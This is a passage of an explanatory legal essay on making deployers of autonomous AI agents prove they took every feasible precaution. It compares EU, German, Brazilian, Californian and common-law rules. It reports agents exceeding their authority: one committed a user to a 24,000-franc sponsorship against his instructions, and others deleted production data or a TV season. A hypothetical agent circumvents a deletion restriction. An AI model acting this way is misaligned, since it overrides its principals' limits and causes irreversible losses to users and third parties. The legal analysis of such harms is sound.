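# Reverse burden of proof for deployers of autonomous AI agents

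## The question and the terms it needs

When one person's carelessness costs another money, the injured person usually has to prove the carelessness to get compensation. Under a reverse burden of proof, the defendant has to persuade the court on a particular issue, and loses if it cannot. One proposal would put this burden on organisations that use AI agents, which are software systems that carry out a task over many steps without a person choosing each one. If an agent caused harm while acting on its own, the organisation using it would have to prove that it had taken every feasible measure to prevent the harm.

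An incident from January 2026 illustrates what there is to prove. Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny technology startup in San Francisco, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum, an annual meeting of politicians and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. One evening he asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot and went to bed. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, the agent looked up people connected with the event, texted them, and negotiated a slot after a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland. Against Heyneman's instructions, it also agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 just to attend.

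Suppose the organisers had sued Heyneman for the 24,000 francs. Their best evidence would be the text messages, and the businessman would have his own copy. They would have no copy of the instruction Heyneman typed before going to bed, which could matter a good deal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that an agent's order binds the deployer if the agent is the deployer's instrument and is acting within its scope. Heyneman could produce the instruction, but even that might not settle the matter. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) discusses the Davos case and notes that a user may authorise broad outreach while intending only meetings or a speaking slot, so the wording of the authorisation can support either side. Yao thinks a general request of this sort should not authorise a five-figure commitment. Yao would have a court examine the instruction, the agent's searches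 and messages, the transcript of the negotiation, the sponsorship terms, any approvals, and any on-screen warnings. Of these, the organisers would hold only the negotiation and its terms.

Heyneman might instead have tried to recover his money from Shortwave, the startup that built the agent, Tasklet. He would then want to show that the product let an agent promise large sums without checking first. In late November 2026, Tasklet's documentation stated that the agent is instructed to get approval before it uses a saved payment card, but that "there is no enforced per-purchase approval gate or spending limit". This is only partial evidence for Heyneman, since it describes the product some ten months later and concerns card payments, while the Davos commitment was a promise in a text message. Shortwave could also point to the instruction in its defence. Its chief executive, Andrew Lee, told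 CBS News that problems of this kind can arise when a user's prompt gives the AI conflicting instructions. Determining whether Heyneman's prompt did so would require the record of that evening.

### Agents and the people around them

An AI agent uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps, without a person choosing each step. Yao compares this with an ordinary chatbot. A chatbot asked to draft an email produces text, which the user reads and decides whether to send. An agent asked to book the cheapest flight for next week's conference may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the payment details and complete the booking without further input from the user. To do this, the agent breaks the instruction into smaller goals, picks a tool for each one, such as a web search or a piece of code, checks the result and revises its plan. Lee (2025), in *Introducing Tasklet*, used this independence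 as a selling point, advertising a product that works around the clock "without your input".

The developer is whoever builds the model or the agent product. An agent can have more than one developer. Shortwave built Tasklet, for example, which runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts an agent to work for its own purposes and sets the agent's task and permissions. The user is the person who gives the agent its instructions.

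Heyneman was both deployer and user. In a company the two roles are usually separate, because an employee types the request while the company decides what the agent is for and what it may access. Tasklet, for example, is a developer that supplies a set of tools, and its customers, as deployers, choose which of them each agent can use on each connected account. One agent might have permission to read a mailbox and another to send from it.

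EU law makes a similar distinction, but uses "provider" or "manufacturer" instead of "developer". The AI Act, the EU's main statute on artificial intelligence, gives separate duties to deployers of systems it classes as high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says their primary duty concerning misuse is to take appropriate technical and organisational measures so that they use the system according to its instructions. Other writers use "deployer" more loosely. Yao, for example, often groups "developer or deployer" together as the side that equips the agent, as opposed to the user. Under the definition above, a firm that buys an off-the-shelf agent and uses it in its own business is a deployer, even if it has written no code.

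### Fault and proof

For the purposes of compensation, fault means failing to take the care that a reasonable person or organisation would have taken in the same position. A shop is at fault if a customer slips on a drink left on the floor all afternoon, but probably not if the customer slips two seconds after the spill. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains a classic American test for fault, which compares the burden of a precaution with the likelihood and size of the harm. Fault also depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, though nobody has to foresee the exact chain of events. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies this to agents, arguing that deployers already know or ought to know that agents can cause harm by exceeding their instructions, because such incidents have been published.

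Proving fault is a separate matter from being at fault, and lawyers have four terms for the parts of it.

The legal burden is the duty to persuade the court on an issue. Whoever bears it loses if the evidence leaves the issue open. Suppose a cyclist and a van collide at a junction, and the cyclist sues the van driver. Each swears that the other went through a red light, there are no other witnesses, and the judge finds both equally believable. The cyclist loses for failing to persuade the court, even though the judge has not decided that the cyclist was lying.

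The evidential burden is the lighter duty to produce enough evidence for the court to consider an issue at all. A diner who blames a restaurant's oysters for her illness needs some evidence, perhaps a doctor's report, or the judge can dismiss her claim before the restaurant has answered it. The report gets her claim considered, but to win she still has to persuade the judge that the oysters were to blame.

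The standard of proof is how sure the court has to be. In English-speaking countries, the usual standard in a claim for compensation is "more likely than not". A judge who thinks it 60% likely that a plumber left a valve open can order the plumber to pay for the flooded kitchen, but 60% would be far too low for a criminal conviction. Many courts in continental Europe set a higher standard in civil cases and require the judge to be convinced.

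A presumption is a rule that once a party proves one fact, the court must treat a second fact as true, usually until the opponent disproves it. In the standard example, a landlord proves that she posted a correctly addressed letter, and the court may then have to treat the letter as delivered unless the tenant shows that it never came.

The legal burden decides a case only when the evidence doesn't answer the question. If a traffic camera filmed whether the van or the cyclist went through the red light, the footage determines whether the cyclist wins, no matter who had the burden.

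Let *p* be the probability that the defendant was careless, as judged after hearing all the evidence, and suppose the standard of proof is "more likely than not". If the claimant (the injured person who seeks compensation) bears the burden, the claimant wins when *p* > 0.5. If the defendant must prove that it was careful, the claimant wins when *p* ≥ 0.5. The two rules give different results only when *p* = 0.5, which makes the reversal look like a technicality.

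When there is plenty of evidence, the burden of proof is little more than a tie-breaker. But judges do not actually work with a number, and a judge who has heard nothing about what went on inside a company has no sensible basis for estimating *p*, the probability that the claimant is right. That judge will find the point unproved, so the side with the burden loses. A stricter standard of proof also makes the burden matter in more cases. If the court had to be at least 90% sure, a claimant with the burden would need *p* to be at least 0.9, a defendant with the burden would need it to be at most 0.1, and the side with the burden would lose every case in between.

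### The proposal in four parts

With these terms in place, the proposal is short enough to set out in full.

1. The trigger: the claimant proves that they suffered harm, and that an AI agent which the defendant had deployed caused it through a step that no person chose.
2. What the deployer must prove: that it took every feasible step to prevent the harm. A feasible step is a precaution that was practically possible for the deployer at the time, given what it knew and could afford.
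3. The standard: the ordinary civil one, which in the common-law form used here means more likely than not.
4. The result of failure: the court treats the deployer as at fault and orders it to compensate the claimant. This happens if the evidence shows that the deployer left out a feasible step, and also if the evidence leaves the question open.

The proposal places a legal burden on the deployer, which must prove that it took care. Some evidence of care, even enough to make the judge take the point seriously, does not meet that burden. The claimant must still prove the loss and the agent's part in it. A deployer that proves its care owes nothing under this rule, whereas under strict liability a defendant pays for harm whether or not it was careful.

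Taking "every feasible step" demands more than the reasonable care in the shop example, and how much more depends on which precautions were available and what they cost. One precaution Lee described in the New York Times report that The Star reprinted is to let an agent draft any number of emails but stop it from sending any without checking with the user.

The Davos case does not fit these four parts very well. Heyneman was both the deployer and the person who lost money, and the organisers' complaint would have been about a broken promise to pay. The proposal is mainly about outsiders, people who never chose to use the agent but suffer a loss because somebody else did.

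### A running example: the deleted records

In a hypothetical case, a logistics firm holds records for a customer and assigns an agent to cut storage costs. Overnight, the agent deletes the records, and the customer loses €400,000 as a result. The firm is the deployer, the employee who typed the instruction is the user, the company that built the agent is the developer, and the customer is the claimant.

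Real agents have done similar things. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that an AI agent caused the company PocketOS to lose three months of customer data in nine seconds. Its founder, Jer Crane, blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others, while people online blamed Crane. *Cruce de cables* (Wicho, 2026) describes what appears to be the same incident and says that the loss was temporary. In Sweden, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season of a television show, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The premiere was delayed, and TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* puts the reported loss at "hundreds of days" of production work.

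In the invented case, the customer can prove that the records existed one day and were gone the next, and it can use its accounts to show the €400,000 loss. But it cannot see the agent's instructions, permissions or logs, so it cannot tell how careful the firm was. The firm may have told the agent never to touch customer records and withheld permission to delete them, and the deletion may have resulted from a fault that nobody could have known about. Or the firm may have typed a one-line instruction, given the agent access to everything and left it unsupervised.

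Here is how the case comes out under each rule, depending on what the court learns about the firm.

| What the evidence shows | Customer must prove lack of reasonable care | Firm must prove every feasible step |
|---|---|---|
| The firm was careless | Customer wins | Customer wins |
| The firm took reasonable care but left out a feasible step | Firm wins | Customer wins |
| The firm took every feasible step | Firm wins | Firm wins |
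| Nothing either way | Firm wins | Customer wins |

The proposal and the ordinary rule give different results in two situations, for different reasons. When the court learns nothing either way, the customer wins under the proposal because the burden of proof has moved to the firm. When the court learns that the firm took reasonable care but left out a feasible step, the evidence is clear, so the burden of proof doesn't affect the result. The customer wins there because the proposal also requires more care than the ordinary rule does. A legislature could adopt either change without the other.

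## Which issue the burden covers and what makes it move

Under the ordinary rule, the customer with the deleted records must prove carelessness and show that it caused the loss. If the customer sues the agent's developer, it may have to prove that the agent was defective. A legislature can move the burden on any one of these issues and leave the rest with the customer, who might still lose on one of those.

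Fault is about conduct. If the burden of proof on fault shifts to the logistics firm, the firm has to prove that it was careful with the agent's instructions, permissions and supervision.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people can rightly expect, even if its maker took great care. Whether an agent is defective is a separate question from whether the firm using it was careless, since a firm can misuse a good agent or buy a bad one despite taking care. Moving the burden of proof on defect therefore helps the customer against the developer, who would have to prove that the agent was safe enough, but does little to help the customer against the firm.

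Causation has two links in this example. The customer can prove that the deletion caused the €400,000 loss, but proving that the firm's carelessness caused the deletion is much harder. Suppose a former employee testifies that nobody tested the agent before that night. The firm can reply that the agent would have passed any test and deleted the records anyway. If the customer has the burden on causation, it has to persuade the court that testing would have prevented the deletion. If that burden moves to the firm, the firm has to prove that testing would have made no difference.

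The four-part proposal shifts the burden of proof on fault and, less obviously, on this harder link too. If the firm cannot prove that it took every feasible step, it pays, and the customer does not have to show which missing step would have saved the records. The firm could still argue that the test it skipped could never have caught this problem and so was not a step "to prevent the harm," but it would have to prove that.

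### Help that leaves the legal burden alone

A legislature worried mainly about defendants who stay silent could give the firm only an evidential burden. Once the customer proved that the agent deleted the records, the firm would have to produce some evidence of care or lose. A copy of the agent's permission settings might be enough, and the customer would then still have to prove carelessness. The customer would see evidence it could not otherwise have seen, but the firm would choose which evidence to produce.

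A duty to disclose takes that choice away. The court orders the firm to hand over the instruction, the permission settings and the record of what the agent did, and the customer builds its case from them. English and American courts have long had wide powers to order disclosure, while many courts in continental Europe have narrower ones. If the documents show a one-line instruction and unlimited access, the customer will probably win without a change in the burden of proof. If the record does not explain the deletion, or the firm kept no record, disclosure does not help the customer unless the court can penalise the firm for the gap.

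Courts can also infer carelessness from the accident itself, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Byrne v Boadle*, an English case of 1863, a barrel fell from a flour dealer's upper window and injured a man in the street. Witnesses saw it fall, but nobody could say why. The judges thought the fall was enough evidence of carelessness, since barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses without it. Later courts settled on two main conditions. The accident must be of a kind that rarely happens without carelessness, and its cause must have been under the defendant's control. In most American states the jury may then infer carelessness but does not have to, and the legal burden stays with the claimant.

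Whether a deleted database resembles a falling barrel is partly a question of frequencies. Let *c* be the share of deployers who are careless, and suppose their agents wrongly delete records *k* times as often as the agents of careful deployers. Given a deletion, the probability that the deployer was careless is

*ck* / (*ck* + 1 − *c*).

Suppose one deployer in five is careless and carelessness makes deletions ten times as frequent. The probability that a deployer whose agent caused a deletion was careless is then about 71%, and the inference is sound. If carelessness makes deletions only three times as frequent, the probability drops to about 43%, and the customer should lose. Judges have far more experience with heavy objects than with AI agents, so at present they would be guessing at both *c* and *k*. Published incidents don't help much, because they rarely show how many careful deployers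 had the same problem. The condition about control is also doubtful, because the deployer set the agent's permissions, but the developer built the agent and may have updated it the week before.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general-purpose law, including the ordinary law of compensation, is as ready for AI as it was for earlier technologies, and that legal change in response to new technology should be rare, modest and general. *Res ipsa loquitur* fits this view well because judges developed it for accidents such as falling flour barrels and could extend it to agents without a new statute. They could become more or less willing to infer negligence as they learned how agents fail. In the meantime, early claimants would lose cases that later claimants with the same facts might win.

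### Moving the burden on defect

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), helps claimants more than any of these tools, but it helps them with defect and causation, not fault. It covers products, including software, that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The manufacturer's liability is strict, so neither side has to prove anything about its fault.

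Suppose the logistics firm was storing a private person's family photographs instead of a company's records, and the owner sues the agent's developer. Under Article 9, she first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must then order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with trade secrets protected. According to the preamble to the adopted text, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), this can include new documents that the developer must compile from material it already has. But Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. The firm may well have the instruction and the log, and because it is not the defendant, the Directive leaves disclosure by it to national law.

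Article 10 starts from the ordinary rule that the claimant proves the defect, the damage and the causal link. But the court must presume a defect if any of these is true:

- The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires.
- The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent this sort of damage. The preamble gives the example of a product without the logging that the law requires.
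- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use, as when a glass bottle explodes.

The owner of the photographs would probably try to show an obvious malfunction first. If the firm had told the agent never to touch customers' files, deleting them looks like a malfunction. If the firm had told it only to cut storage costs, the developer can reply that the agent was doing its job, even if it went too far. Once the owner proves a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage, if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage.

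Article 10(4) applies when claimants face excessive difficulties in proving defect or causation even after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity. They need only show that the defect, or the causal link, is likely, and the court then presumes it. The owner would have to argue that proof is too difficult, but she would not have to prove the difficulty or explain how the AI system works. If her evidence made a defect 60% likely, she would ordinarily lose in a country whose judges have to be about 90% sure, but could succeed under Article 10(4). In Ireland, where the standard is already "more likely than not", the article would help her much less.

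The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The European Union's preamble describes Article 10(4) as sharing risk fairly "while avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". This is partly accurate, because the owner still loses if the evidence leaves the question of defect entirely open. But once she has shown that a defect is likely, the developer bears the risk of anything that remains unexplained, and the rule then works much like a reversal.

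EU judges had already made product liability claims somewhat easier to prove. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling, *Boston Scientific*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. In a 2017 vaccine case, *Sanofi Pasteur*, the court allowed national judges to rely on serious, specific and consistent presumptions even where scientists had reached no consensus. The pacemaker ruling could help people harmed by agents, because thousands of customers may run the same version of an agent. If that version has deleted other people's files as well, that is some evidence about what happened to the photographs.

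### Why most deployers fall outside the Directive

None of this helps anyone with a claim against the logistics firm. Article 8 makes manufacturers, importers and certain others in the supply chain liable, but not companies that merely use a product in their business.

A deployer can count as a manufacturer in law if it builds an agent for its own use, or if it substantially modifies somebody else's product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service or makes it available to others. Product-safety rules may define which modifications are substantial. Where they don't, the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the existing hazard or increase the risk.

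Ordinary configuration will seldom meet both conditions. The firm certainly increased the risk when it connected the agent to its storage account and allowed it to delete files, but the developer of a general-purpose agent expects customers to do this. Retraining the model for a job its developer did not anticipate, or disabling a built-in approval step, would be more likely to meet both conditions. Even then, the firm escapes liability if it proves that the defect lay in a part of the product that its modification did not affect.

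The company in the original example is worse off than the owner of the photographs. Only natural persons can claim compensation under the Directive, and it does not cover data used for professional purposes. It also excludes pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from an injury or from damage to the kinds of property or data it covers. The company's €400,000 claim would fail under the Directive even if the developer admitted the defect, so the company would have to rely on national law.

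### Moving the burden on causation

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, including claims against deployers. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it foresaw no agreement. The directive's main provision would have had courts presume the harder of the two causal links, that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did or failed to do.

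To benefit, and leaving aside any claim under its contract with the firm, the customer with the deleted records would have had to get through these steps:

1. Prove that the firm broke a duty of care that the law imposes directly to protect against this kind of damage.
2. Persuade the court that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the agent did.
3. Prove that what the agent did caused the loss.

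The firm could then have rebutted the presumption of causation. For high-risk AI systems, the court could also have ordered the firm to disclose evidence and presumed a breach of duty if it refused. An agent that tidies up storage is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, so the customer would have had no such help in proving a breach. The court would also have presumed causation for this customer only if it thought causation excessively difficult to prove.

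Under this rule, if the former employee's testimony had helped prove that the firm neglected a duty to test the agent, the customer would not have had to show that testing would have saved the records. Without the testimony, the customer would have failed at the first step, because it still had to prove fault. The Commission considered reversing the burden of proof but chose presumptions instead, to avoid exposing businesses to liability risks that might hold back innovation. Its draft still let EU countries keep national rules that favoured claimants more, including reversals.

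### Moving the burden on fault

Germany's highest civil court had moved the burden of proving fault more than fifty years earlier, in a case about a poultry vaccine. In 1963 a poultry farmer had a vet vaccinate the flock against fowl pest, a viral disease. A few days later the disease broke out, and more than 4,000 birds died. The vaccine turned out to contain live virus. The farmer had no contract with the manufacturer, so the claim depended on fault, but the farmer could not find out what had gone wrong in the factory.

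In its judgment of 26 November 1968, the Federal Court of Justice held that once a claimant proves that a defectively manufactured product caused the damage in normal use, the manufacturer must explain how the defect arose and show that it was not at fault. The court reasoned that the manufacturer organises production and can investigate it, while an outsider cannot. The ruling shifted only the burden of proof on fault, so the claimant, a farmer, still had to prove the defect and the damage it caused.

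The customer whose records were deleted may find it easier to sue for breach of contract. German contract law already presumes that a party who breaks a contract is responsible for the breach, so the firm would have to prove that it was not responsible. EU data-protection law also reverses the burden of proof for some claims. The fowl-pest rule matters most for claimants who have no contract with the defendant.

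Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 comes closer to the proposal on AI agents than either EU directive. *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso* (Mulholland, 2026) quotes the current Article 37. Under that article, the judge must reverse the burden of proof when the victim is *hipossuficiente*, meaning at a serious disadvantage in resources or knowledge, or when the way the AI system works makes it excessively onerous for the victim to prove the requirements of civil liability. Brazil's consumer code already allows judges to reverse the burden for consumers but doesn't require it.

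"The requirements of civil liability" include causation as well as fault, so the logistics firm might have to prove that nothing it did led to the deletion. How much the firm has to disprove depends on which code governs the claim. Under Articles 35 and 36, the consumer code governs consumer claims and the Civil Code governs other claims. The judge considers the system's autonomy and degree of risk when choosing the liability rule for those other claims.

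An earlier version of the bill was simpler. Campos Thomaz's *Memorando Projeto de lei sobre inteligencia artificial no Brasil* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes strict liability for high-risk and excessive-risk systems, along with presumed fault and a reversed burden. Mulholland considers the move away from a regime based on risk classes a step backwards and expects that many victims will be unable to prove their case. Article 37 should help many of them, but neither side knows who bears the burden until the judge has assessed the victim's position and the difficulty of proof. A deployer deciding which records to keep therefore can't tell whether it will need them.

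Brazil's Senate has passed the bill, but the text may still change in the Chamber of Deputies. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026) reported in June that the deputy responsible for the bill there was still drafting his report. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported in July that Congress had put off the vote until after the elections. On 1 October the bill was still before the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

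### Taking away an excuse

California made a much smaller change. Its AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to any defendant who developed, modified or used AI, which includes deployers. Under FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, they may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The best-known attempt at that argument failed even though no special statute barred it. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight for his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for legislators,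 discusses the case and acknowledges that there were no examples of such a defence succeeding.

Gervais and Nay (2026) give a more general reason to reject the excuse in *The Phantom Agent*. They argue that the law can treat AI systems as agents without legal personality and attribute their conduct to identifiable people or companies, using the rules that already cover employees, corporations and electronic contracts. If that is right, a firm cannot defend itself by saying "the agent did it", because the law can treat the agent's act as the firm's own. But attribution only settles whose act the deletion was, so the customer may still have to prove that somebody was careless.

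AB 316 does not change that burden. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, claimants must still establish every element of their case. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy supported the bill but regretted this and wanted the state to go further. The opponents, the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts would exclude any evidence about an AI system's behaviour, even if it was relevant to causation or foreseeability. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records an amendment of 2 September 2025 that addressed this objection. Defendants kept their other defences, and the enacted text expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

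*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, quotes the bill's author calling it "a simple but powerful guardrail". The bill is simple, but how powerful it proves will depend on a distinction that courts may find hard to draw. The logistics firm cannot argue that it owes nothing because the agent acted on its own. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, and its best evidence could be that the agent did something nobody had told it to do.

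### When nobody can say why the agent did it

Suppose the log proves that the agent issued the command that deleted the records. The firm and the developer disclose all their files. Engineers rerun the task a hundred times from the same instruction, and the agent never deletes the records. Nobody can explain why it deleted them the first time, and the customer has no other evidence of carelessness.

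| Rule | What makes the burden move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault rule | Nothing | The customer loses |
| California's AB 316 | Nothing | The customer loses, though the firm may not plead the agent's autonomy |
| *Res ipsa loquitur* | Usually nothing, but the court may infer carelessness | Depends on whether the court thinks careful firms have such accidents too |
| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Proof of a breach of duty that probably influenced the agent | The customer loses, having proved no breach |
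| Product Liability Directive | An obvious malfunction, a likely defect that is too difficult to prove fully, or another Article 10 trigger | A private owner of photographs might win against the developer, but not against the firm |
| Brazil's Article 37 (bill) | The victim's serious disadvantage, or excessive difficulty of proof | If either applies, the firm has to disprove what the customer would otherwise have to prove |
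| The proposal for AI agents | Proof of the harm and of the agent's part in it | The firm loses unless it proves that it took every feasible step |

Under the proposal, the firm can win without explaining the deletion. For instance, it might prove that it had tested the agent and withheld permission to delete, and that the agent got round the restriction through a previously unknown flaw in the storage software. The firm would not have to show why the agent looked for a way round.

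In the fowl-pest case, the German court expected more of the vaccine manufacturer, which had to explain how the live virus got into the bottles. This was fair because the company ran the factory. A deployer knows far more than the customer about the agent's instructions, permissions and supervision, but if it bought the agent from a developer, it may be no better able than the customer to find out what happened inside the model. The court's reasoning therefore supports making the firm prove what it did with the agent, but gives little support for making it pay merely because nobody can explain the model's behaviour.

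## What "every feasible step" requires

If the logistics firm has to prove what it did with the agent, the court still needs to know how much the firm should have done. The law of war defines "feasible" because it requires armies to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. A 1980 treaty protocol on incendiary weapons defines these as precautions that are "practicable or practically possible", considering all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. Commanders have a related duty to take all feasible measures against crimes by their subordinates.

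An attacker may therefore weigh a precaution against its military disadvantage, but the definition gives no rule for how much weight each should get. A firm with the same duty could not tell whether it had to spend €60,000 to remove a small risk. Civil courts have faced this problem with several other standards, from the lenient "reasonable care" to the severe standard of impossibility. These standards are easier to compare using example prices.

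### Three precautions and what they cost

Suppose the agent, without any precautions, has a 5% chance each year of destroying the customer's records, at a loss of €400,000. The expected loss is €20,000 a year. The firm can narrow the agent's permissions, make an employee approve every deletion, and pay for a second system that checks the agent's every action. Each row of the table adds one precaution to those above it, and all costs are yearly.

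| Precaution | Added cost | Risk afterwards | Added benefit | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5% | – | – |
| Narrower permissions | €3,000 | 2% | €12,000 | 0.25 |
| Human approval of deletions | €10,000 | 0.5% | €6,000 | 1.67 |
| Second system checking every action | €60,000 | 0.1% | €1,600 | 37.5 |

The benefit is the fall in the expected loss. Human approval, for example, lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points, so its benefit is 1.5% of €400,000, or €6,000. A ratio above 1 means the precaution costs more than it saves.

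### Reasonable care

The American test that weighs a precaution against the likelihood and size of the harm comes from a case about a shipping accident. In January 1944 a barge carrying flour broke loose in New York harbour and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose, so nobody noticed the leak and it sank. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided that the barge's owner should bear part of the loss.

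Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of the accident (*P*), the size of the loss (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). The owner is at fault if it omits a precaution for which

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand put no figures on these. The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, which raised *P*, but an attendant has to go ashore sometimes, which raised *B*. The court held only that somebody should have been aboard during daylight working hours unless there was a good excuse.

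When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, it makes sense to compare its cost with the fall in *P* × *L*. Under this test, the logistics firm must narrow the agent's permissions, because doing so costs €3,000 and saves €12,000. It need not add human approval, which costs €10,000 and saves €6,000, and it clearly need not add the second system.

The customer's lawyer would try to assess permissions and approval as a package, which costs €13,000 and saves €18,000. The package passes Hand's test only because the net saving from the cheap precaution exceeds the net loss from the expensive one, so a court should assess the two separately.

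### Reasonably practicable

British safety law requires more. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the English Court of Appeal considered the death of a miner on an underground road. A summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), explains that the mine owner had an absolute duty to keep the roof and sides of such roads secure, and could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not "reasonably practicable". The defendant therefore bore the burden of proof, as deployers would under the proposal for AI agents.

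The court held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives two easy cases in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly not.

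The logistics firm's choices are harder. HSE says that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors make a cost grossly disproportionate, and that it has no formula of its own. Its rules of thumb date from a 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. For risks to workers, a precaution may cost up to three times its benefit before the disproportion counts as gross. For risks to the public, the factor is two when the risk is low and ten when it is high. In slides from a meeting of UKOPA (2006), a British association of pipeline operators, the factor is "rarely" more than about 30.

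Human approval costs 1.67 times its benefit, and the second system costs 37.5 times its benefit. If disproportion becomes "gross" anywhere between those two ratios, the firm must add human approval but not the second system. All the British factors fall in that range. But regulators chose them for risks of death or injury, and a court might apply a smaller factor to a company's lost records. At a factor of 1.5, the firm would not have to add human approval and would owe no more than it does under Hand's test.

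Even with a factor of two, a small error in the risk estimate could change the answer. If human approval reduced the risk to 0.8% instead of 0.5%, its benefit would be €4,800, and it would cost more than twice what it saves. Those risks amount to one lost database in 125 years and one in 200, a difference no firm could measure from its own experience. HSE suggests that companies check whether varying their assumptions changes the answer. Because it would here, a firm with the burden of proof would struggle to show that the cost was grossly disproportionate, and would be wise to pay for the approval step.

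### All suitable measures

Article 2050 of the Italian Civil Code applies to activities that are dangerous in themselves or because of the means used. According to a judgment reproduced by Foroeuropeo, an Italian legal website, anyone who causes harm through such an activity must pay compensation unless they prove that they adopted all suitable measures (*tutte le misure idonee*) to avoid the harm. The article has no explicit cost test.

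Italian judges disagree about how strict Article 2050 is. Salanitro (2025), in *I criteri di imputazione della responsabilità civile*, reports that most rulings treat it as a presumption of fault, while a minority, including one from March 2024, treat it as strict liability. In a 2020 ruling that took the majority view, the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, held that the defendant must show it could not have avoided the harm by taking the precautions that the rules of its trade or ordinary care required, and that proving the harm was unforeseeable is not enough. Salanitro adds that even some scholars who do not favour fault-based liability think the article's wording and history point away from strict liability.

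On that view, the logistics firm would have to narrow the agent's permissions. Whether it also needed human approval or the second system would depend on what competent users of agents normally do. The cost of a precaution would matter indirectly, since few trades adopt one that costs 37.5 times its benefit.

The firm might avoid Article 2050, because tidying up storage does not look very dangerous. The rulings indexed in Foroeuropeo's *2050. Responsabilità per l'esercizio di attività pericolose* apply the article to electricity supply, medicines and riding lessons for beginners. But the category can be extended, and until 2018 Italy's data-protection code applied the same rule to anyone who caused harm by processing personal data.

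### All necessary measures

The Warsaw Convention of 1929, a treaty on international air travel, used a stricter phrase. Under Article 20, an airline was not liable if it proved that it and its agents had taken "all necessary measures" to avoid the damage, or that taking them was impossible. Read literally, the first defence is almost useless, because taking every measure necessary to prevent a loss would have prevented it. The literal reading also has little support in the treaty's history. The drafts said "reasonable measures" until the 1929 conference, which adopted the new wording as a drafting point without debating it as a change of substance.

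In *Manufacturers Hanover Trust Co. v. Alitalia Airlines* (Conner, 1977), a federal trial court in New York narrowed "all necessary measures" to "all reasonable measures", meaning precautions that were reasonably available and, taken together, appropriate to the risk. In January 1974 three gunmen, two of them dressed as telephone repairmen, had stolen $200,000 in banknotes from Alitalia's cargo building at Kennedy Airport. Alitalia had a locked room for valuables and had hired an armed guard, whom it seated in an open corridor.

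Alitalia lost anyway. It had not restricted access to the building, and it had no silent alarm connected to the police, which would have cost $200 to install and $300 a year to maintain. The judge acknowledged that these precautions might not have prevented the robbery. The bank did not have to prove that they would have prevented it, and the customer would not have to prove the equivalent under the proposal.

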